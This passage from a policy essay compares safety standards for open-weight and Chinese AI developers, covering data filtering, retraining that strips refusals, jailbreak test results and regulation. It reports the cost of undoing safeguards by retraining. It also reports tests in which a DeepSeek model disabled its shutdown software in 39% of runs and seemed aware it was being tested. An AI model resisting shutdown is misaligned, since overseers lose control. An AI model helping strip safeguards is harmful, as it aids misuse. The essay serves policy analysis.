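Once a follower's model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can put a classifier in front of it. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on this, because users can remove the classifier. It may have no way to match the leader's safeguards, even if it wants to.

### What survives release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable any safety tool outside the model, and that retraining can undo refusals. The safeguards that last are mostly those a developer applies before releasing the weights.

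| Safeguard | After release |
|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | Lost, except on services that host the model |
| Refusal training | Users can remove it |
| Later corrections | Reach only the users who install them |
| Protection against theft | Pointless, since the weights are public |
| Filtered training data | Lasts until someone teaches the model what is missing |
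| Built-in resistance to retraining | Lasts until someone retrains the model for long enough |
| Testing and staged release | Already done, so users can't undo them |

In a staged release, a developer gives a few trusted users access first and publishes the weights last. Protection against theft still matters during the early stages, because a thief could leak the weights before the developer publishes them.

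Developers that release model weights can't recall a flawed model, and it is easy to underestimate how much this matters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August, because users keep their own copies. People were downloading the larger version over 3 million times a month.

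Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a removable classifier supplied with the weights can still prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for unskilled attackers to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models in this way.

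Open weights can also weaken other companies' safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Filtering the training data

Prompts can't extract information a model never learned, so filtering the training data looks like the most promising safeguard for open weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to dangerous biology.

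A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered models on dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one type of test, but did as well on unrelated subjects.

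O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the protection by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so a company that customises a filtered model for its own work is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

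The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied passages used together. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because an attacker could read it without the model's help.

Resisting ten times as much retraining protects a model less than it might seem, because retraining is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a full retraining run like O'Brien's would cost about $50 in computing time. The attacker would also need suitable text and the knowledge to train a model, which not every attacker has.

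In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced the larger models' performance on viral proteins more than the smaller models', and it barely affected performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and this cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

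The cost did rise with model size, starting at about $15 for 650 million parameters. If it kept rising in proportion, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a very rough guess, since it extrapolates a hundredfold from protein models to language models. For comparison, FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude at $14,200 or more. Anthropic can also block a jailbreak after learning of it, whereas a retrained model can circulate indefinitely.

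Other safeguards are even less durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with a leading method of removing knowledge after training. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the strongest filter took 13 times as much text as undoing that method. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models, similarly finds that defences added after the main training largely fail.

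A newer idea is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users. So far, researchers have tried this only on fairly small models.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Since users can remove refusals, a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

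On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released model would therefore have been very misleading. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below the High level in its Preparedness Framework. The retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On four outside tests it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

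According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model hadn't reached High. They also considered whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and on most tests another open model already performed about as well.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. This had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model without those cuts. O'Brien's filters removed far more, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

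Putting the filtered documents back might have made gpt-oss more dangerous, but Wallace and colleagues didn't try this. They also didn't retrain the rival models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

Few developers report anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of popular models released in 2025 by ten leading open-weight developers. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, but only OpenAI reported worst-case retraining, and none mentioned a staged release. Some may have taken precautions without reporting them.

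### One model under three benchmarks

A regulator could require open-weight developers to use the same measures as closed developers, to achieve the same result by any means, or to match the best practice among open-weight developers. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, shows how much the choice matters.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

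| Benchmark | What Inkling would need | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Same measures as closed developers | Classifiers, account monitoring and weight security that users can't remove | No, and neither would any other open-weight model |
| Same result by any means | To be no more useful to attackers, even after modification, than a well-guarded closed model | Only if it lacks the dangerous capabilities |
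| Best practice among open-weight developers | Outside testing, worst-case retraining, filtered data and staged release | Partly |

Requiring the same measures from developers that release model weights would ban every such release, even of a model with no chemistry capability. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a classifier supplied with the weights, but then a very dangerous model could meet the requirement with a safeguard that anyone can delete.

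Requiring the same result makes more sense because the result also depends on what the model can do. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, and the leading closed developer's safeguards stop 95 of them. If Inkling couldn't usefully help any of them even after retraining, then with no safeguards it would still have a better result than the leader's model.

But suppose a retrained Inkling could help 60 of them. To match the leader, Thinking Machines would have to stop at least 55 of the 60. No known safeguard for open weights could do this for long, because one skilled attacker could remove it and share the modified model with the others. Requiring Thinking Machines to match the leader would in effect ban the release of a model this capable until someone invents a much more durable safeguard.

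Thinking Machines' findings compare Inkling with other open-weight models, which could themselves be above the threshold, so they don't settle which case applies to Inkling. Such a comparison can justify a release by any follower, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and together still take open models to a dangerous level.

Suppose a rule lets each new open model score up to three points more than the best existing one on some test. If the danger threshold is 60 points and the best open model scores 50, the fourth release could score 62 even if every developer follows the rule. A regulator therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

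Under the third benchmark, Inkling does well on outside testing but has gaps elsewhere. Thinking Machines retrained it to comply with harmful requests, whereas OpenAI also tried to maximise gpt-oss's dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines presents data filtering as a research question, not a safeguard it used on Inkling. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model's documentation much shorter than he expected from an American developer.

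Z.ai's GLM-5.3 sets a higher standard for staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines made Inkling's full weights available at launch, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), but held back the smaller version for more testing.

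The third benchmark is attractive because Thinking Machines could close most of these gaps without giving up open release. But a developer could run every test, find that its model is dangerous and release the weights anyway, so the benchmark also needs to include a willingness to withhold them.

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers should suspend a release when a model crosses certain danger thresholds. An open-weight model counts as crossing them at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can add safeguards around it.

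### The case for open release

A ban on releasing dangerous models would have drawbacks. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function, and Thinking Machines argues that such work showed how shallow refusal training is. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own computers. Developers can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and small firms can build products without training a model from scratch or depending on one supplier.

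Closed developers can offer some of these benefits too. They can give selected researchers access to the weights, or let customers retrain a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can still monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says it captures most of the benefits of openness. Users of a service like this aren't fully independent, because the company can still raise its prices, change the model or shut the service down.

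Developers cannot recall weights once they release them, which is a good reason for caution when the evidence is unclear. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after launch, a closed developer can restrict the model that day, but an open-weight developer can do little more than warn people. Waiting deprives users of the model's benefits in the meantime, but the developer can still publish the weights later. Thinking Machines points out that a model may become safer to release as society's defences improve.

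### Mistral's objection

The French developer Mistral, which releases open-weight models, came last in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to a report carried by NDTV. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that his organisation had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

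Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators covers protecting safeguards against users who retrain the model, which is far harder for a company that releases its weights. A ranking that counted account bans or security against theft would similarly disadvantage open-weight developers.

However, this explains very little of Mistral's score. The retraining indicator is one of nine indicators in its domain, and there are six domains. If every indicator and domain counted equally, raising Mistral from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 to its overall score of 0.33. Mistral would still be behind DeepSeek, another open-weight developer, which scored 0.47.

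The institute mainly recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage with existential risks and improve its weak results on safety tests. Mistral could do all of this while still releasing its weights.

### Fair distinction or exemption

A regulator could put open-weight developers in their own subcategory, as the EPA does with some industrial plants. The comparison is imperfect because a developer chooses to publish its weights, while a kiln owner has little control over the local clay.

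A separate class for open-weight developers is fair if it asks them for different measures. It should require tests of worst-case retraining, which matter less for a closed model, but not account bans, which can't be enforced on a model that people run at home. If the class also accepts a worse result, it becomes an exemption for the riskier choice. xAI could then escape a duty to strengthen Grok's safeguards by publishing Grok's weights, which would leave the public less protected.

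Open-weight developers could object that a standard based on closed models' results favours companies that sell access to their models. This objection is serious if the standard covers every kind of misuse, since almost any capable model can help someone write a fraudulent email. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where even a small increase in risk could outweigh the benefits of a more competitive market.

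The fairest arrangement would require every open-weight developer to match the best practice of its peers and, where the possible harm is extreme, to achieve the same result as the leading closed developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also treats responsibility for safeguards as part of a commitment to openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

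A developer that can't meet the standard for extreme harms could still sell access to its model with classifiers in place, or let customers retrain the model on the developer's computers. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users. Any of these users could still leak the weights, so this would work best with few users and good security.

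## Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) all publish model weights, so the difficulties of open release apply to them too. They also work under a different government, have trouble buying the best chips, and are mostly out of reach of American and European regulators. A benchmark for them could come from the world's leading developer, other Chinese developers, or Chinese law.

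Attackers have no reason to care which country a model comes from, which favours comparing Chinese developers with the world's leading developer. Comparing them with their Chinese peers is fairer in one way, because their circumstances are similar. If Z.ai can make an open-weight model resist jailbreaks with the chips it can get, Moonshot probably can too. Chinese law has the advantage of being enforceable, since only the Chinese government can inspect these companies' offices or fine them in China.

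Suppose four equally capable Chinese models stop 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people who want help with a weapon, while the world's leading developer's model stops 95%. Chinese law doesn't specify what share a model must stop for this kind of harm.

| What the four must match | Share they must stop | Successes among 100 attackers who all use the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| The world's leader | 95% | 5 |
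| The best Chinese developer | 50% | 50 |
| The median Chinese developer | 25% | 75 |
| Chinese law | No figure | 90 |

Even the strictest Chinese comparison would let ten times as many attackers succeed as the leader's standard would. How much this matters in practice depends on how far behind Chinese safeguards actually are.

### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also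 has public weights, so public weights alone probably don't explain the gap.

CAISI ran copies of the weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* points out. A careful attacker would do the same, but the results don't show whether DeepSeek adds any filters to its own chatbot.

CAISI's July 2026 results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and combined them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But when CAISI asked it, with no openly malicious purpose, to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it refused none of the ten tasks. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese ones. None of 31 public attacks hijacked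 it.

In these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American developers' classifiers on and ran the Chinese models without any. This fairly compares what attackers can get, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without classifiers, but it is a less fair comparison of the companies' efforts. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In the 32-step network attack that AISI also used on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. It never ran its own code on the target in any of 41 other tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The American models ran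 with their classifiers off so the testers could measure ability, so the test doesn't show how much weaker Kimi K3's safeguards are than theirs.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI found a widening capability gap while an independent index found a fairly steady one. The possible bias is a reason to want other testers, but CAISI's jailbreak results have some outside support, since DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused very few of BioTIER's dangerous questions.

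Cisco, which sells security products, ran an earlier test with 50 harmful prompts. SecurityWeek reports that Cisco's attacks succeeded every time against DeepSeek's model and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1. Success rates for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one other developer also had very weak safeguards.

Chinese groups have begun to publish their own tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. The model did better than earlier V4 models on several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when testers had told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun says that it received no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek,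 and that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. These results concern how an agent behaves, not whether it helps criminals, so they neither confirm nor contradict CAISI's.

Chinese companies publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found published safety results for 31 of them, and for nine by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

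The 3.6% probably exaggerates the problem. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model and released it in ten sizes would therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, and stresses that companies may test models without publishing the results. DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

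### What Chinese rules require

China regulates chatbots more heavily than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output within state content limits. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

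Some of the requirements are numerical. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, said that a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. This is an absolute standard that counts both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. But the risks it covers are mostly political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights, so a model could pass and still help someone make a nerve agent.

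SemiAnalysis concludes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users and don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. Capability-based risks appear instead in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that version 2.0 added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a scheme for grading risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the theft of model weights as a risk. It also acknowledges that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

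The framework isn't binding, but Chinese companies can't safely ignore it. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes how the framework's contents pass into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into company practice. Officials have already begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

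For now, Chinese companies largely decide for themselves how hard it should be to get weapons advice from their models and how well to protect unreleased weights. A benchmark based on current Chinese law would therefore have strict requirements for political content but weak ones for pandemic risks.

Chinese regulators may know more about the companies' safety problems than outsiders do. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville also describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it. Z.ai now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. A Chinese regulator could therefore compare developers using information that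 foreign testers don't have.

The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index largely reflect China's regulatory environment, not the companies' own leadership on safety. It also calls total reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" towards existential risk. Regulation may explain why none of the three scored zero. But they all face the same rules, so it can't explain why DeepSeek scored only about half as much as the other two.

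### Voluntary commitments

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. Signatories promised to publish a framework defining intolerable risks and explaining how they would avoid them. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had not published a framework. Z.ai staff have since helped Concordia AI write one for open-weight models in general.

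In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments included setting up safety teams and testing models by attacking them. A company could do both and still release a model that failed its tests, so commitments like these can't serve as a benchmark for results.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have gone further in defining dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies their framework to seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research that runs out of control. For each, the Laboratory considers where people will use the model, who might cause harm and which of the model's abilities would help them do so. The same knowledge of viruses would therefore count as more dangerous in a model that anyone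 can download than in one that only a few hospitals use. This is close to the capability-matched approach in Western developers' policies, so a common benchmark wouldn't have to introduce a foreign idea to China, though Chinese developers would still have to adopt the benchmark.

### Objections to the leader's standard

In the week after its October release, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose between many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens that week, according to Fangcun. That makes it hard to argue that foreigners won't use the model enough for its safeguards to matter. Nearly all of those users presumably had legitimate purposes, but they show how quickly people will switch to a Chinese model. If Chinese developers were held to a lower benchmark, attackers could switch too, at least for harms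 that Chinese models are capable enough to help with.

Defenders sometimes need less restricted models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, The Standard reports. This is a good argument against making Chinese models refuse every cybersecurity request that American ones refuse. The argument is much weaker in biology, where few defenders urgently need instructions for growing a pathogen.

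The shortage of chips is a more serious objection. If a developer can't buy more chips, a classifier that adds 1% to the computation takes computing power away from customers instead of just costing the developer money.

| Safeguard | Extra computation | Share of a fixed supply of chips it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 1% | 1% |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 20% | 17% |
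| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | 19% |

A developer with scarce chips could reasonably ask for more time before it has to monitor its agents as closely as OpenAI does. But scarce chips don't excuse leaving dangerous material in its training data, since filtering adds very little to the compute needed for training. The developer should also be able to run the classifiers that use less compute.

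Chinese critics also question who gets to choose the benchmark. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower frontier development, the state newspaper China Daily compared them to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". State media have an interest in saying so, but the suspicion has some basis. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former American official, recommends both safety standards for Chinese models and measures to "degrade China's AI developers". A company that expects those measures will not be keen to cooperate on the standards.

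A standard based on test results would be easier to defend than an instruction to copy Anthropic, because Chinese scientists could check the results themselves.

### Giving a benchmark reach

A foreign benchmark that nobody can enforce may do some harm. Suppose two equally capable Chinese developers each stop 20% of attackers, and only the one that wants American customers spends $25 million to stop 95%. Attackers can switch to its rival's model, where 80% still succeed. The rival can also undercut the prices of the developer that paid for better safeguards.

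The most obvious pressure on Chinese developers is the risk of losing access to foreign customers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release, at first voluntarily. Passing could later become a condition of entering the American market, whatever a model's country of origin. But TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he didn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

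The threat of losing the American market matters only to developers that expect to earn money there. Moonshot apparently does. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. A government could forbid American cloud companies to sign such an agreement until the model passes its tests. The Commerce Department already has powers it could use for this, according to Just Security, and has used them against Russian antivirus software and Chinese connected cars.

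A ban on hosting would do little to stop attackers who run the model on their own computers, and it would deprive legitimate customers of a cheap model. A better rule might let cloud companies host Kimi K3 if they put their own classifiers in front of it and monitor accounts. The hosted service would have to match the leading developer's results, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would have to agree. Microsoft says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and that it leaves safety testing to the customer.

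Voluntary standards can become binding in both the United States and China. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, can't compel anyone to follow its guidelines, but defence contracts now require compliance with one of its guides to protecting sensitive information. TC260's frameworks can become binding when Chinese regulators turn them into national standards. The two governments could therefore adopt the same test for biological misuse through their own institutions, without either accepting the other's authority.

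They would also need to trust each other's results. Under mutual recognition, an American regulator would accept a test by an approved Chinese laboratory, and vice versa. One possible Chinese candidate is CAICT, a government-affiliated think tank that has run AI safety evaluations since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). But in either country, a laboratory that depends on its government may hesitate to fail a national champion, so each side should be able to retest a sample of the other's models. This is easy when the weights are public.

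The NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group with Concordia AI that will include experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States. The group plans to compare how different organisations test models' biological abilities and agree on the minimum that each should report. The agreement would be voluntary and would cover what models can do, not how well safeguards work. Still, it would make it harder for a developer to pass by choosing an easy test, and it gives China and the United States a place to start working together on a danger that could spread from either country to the other.
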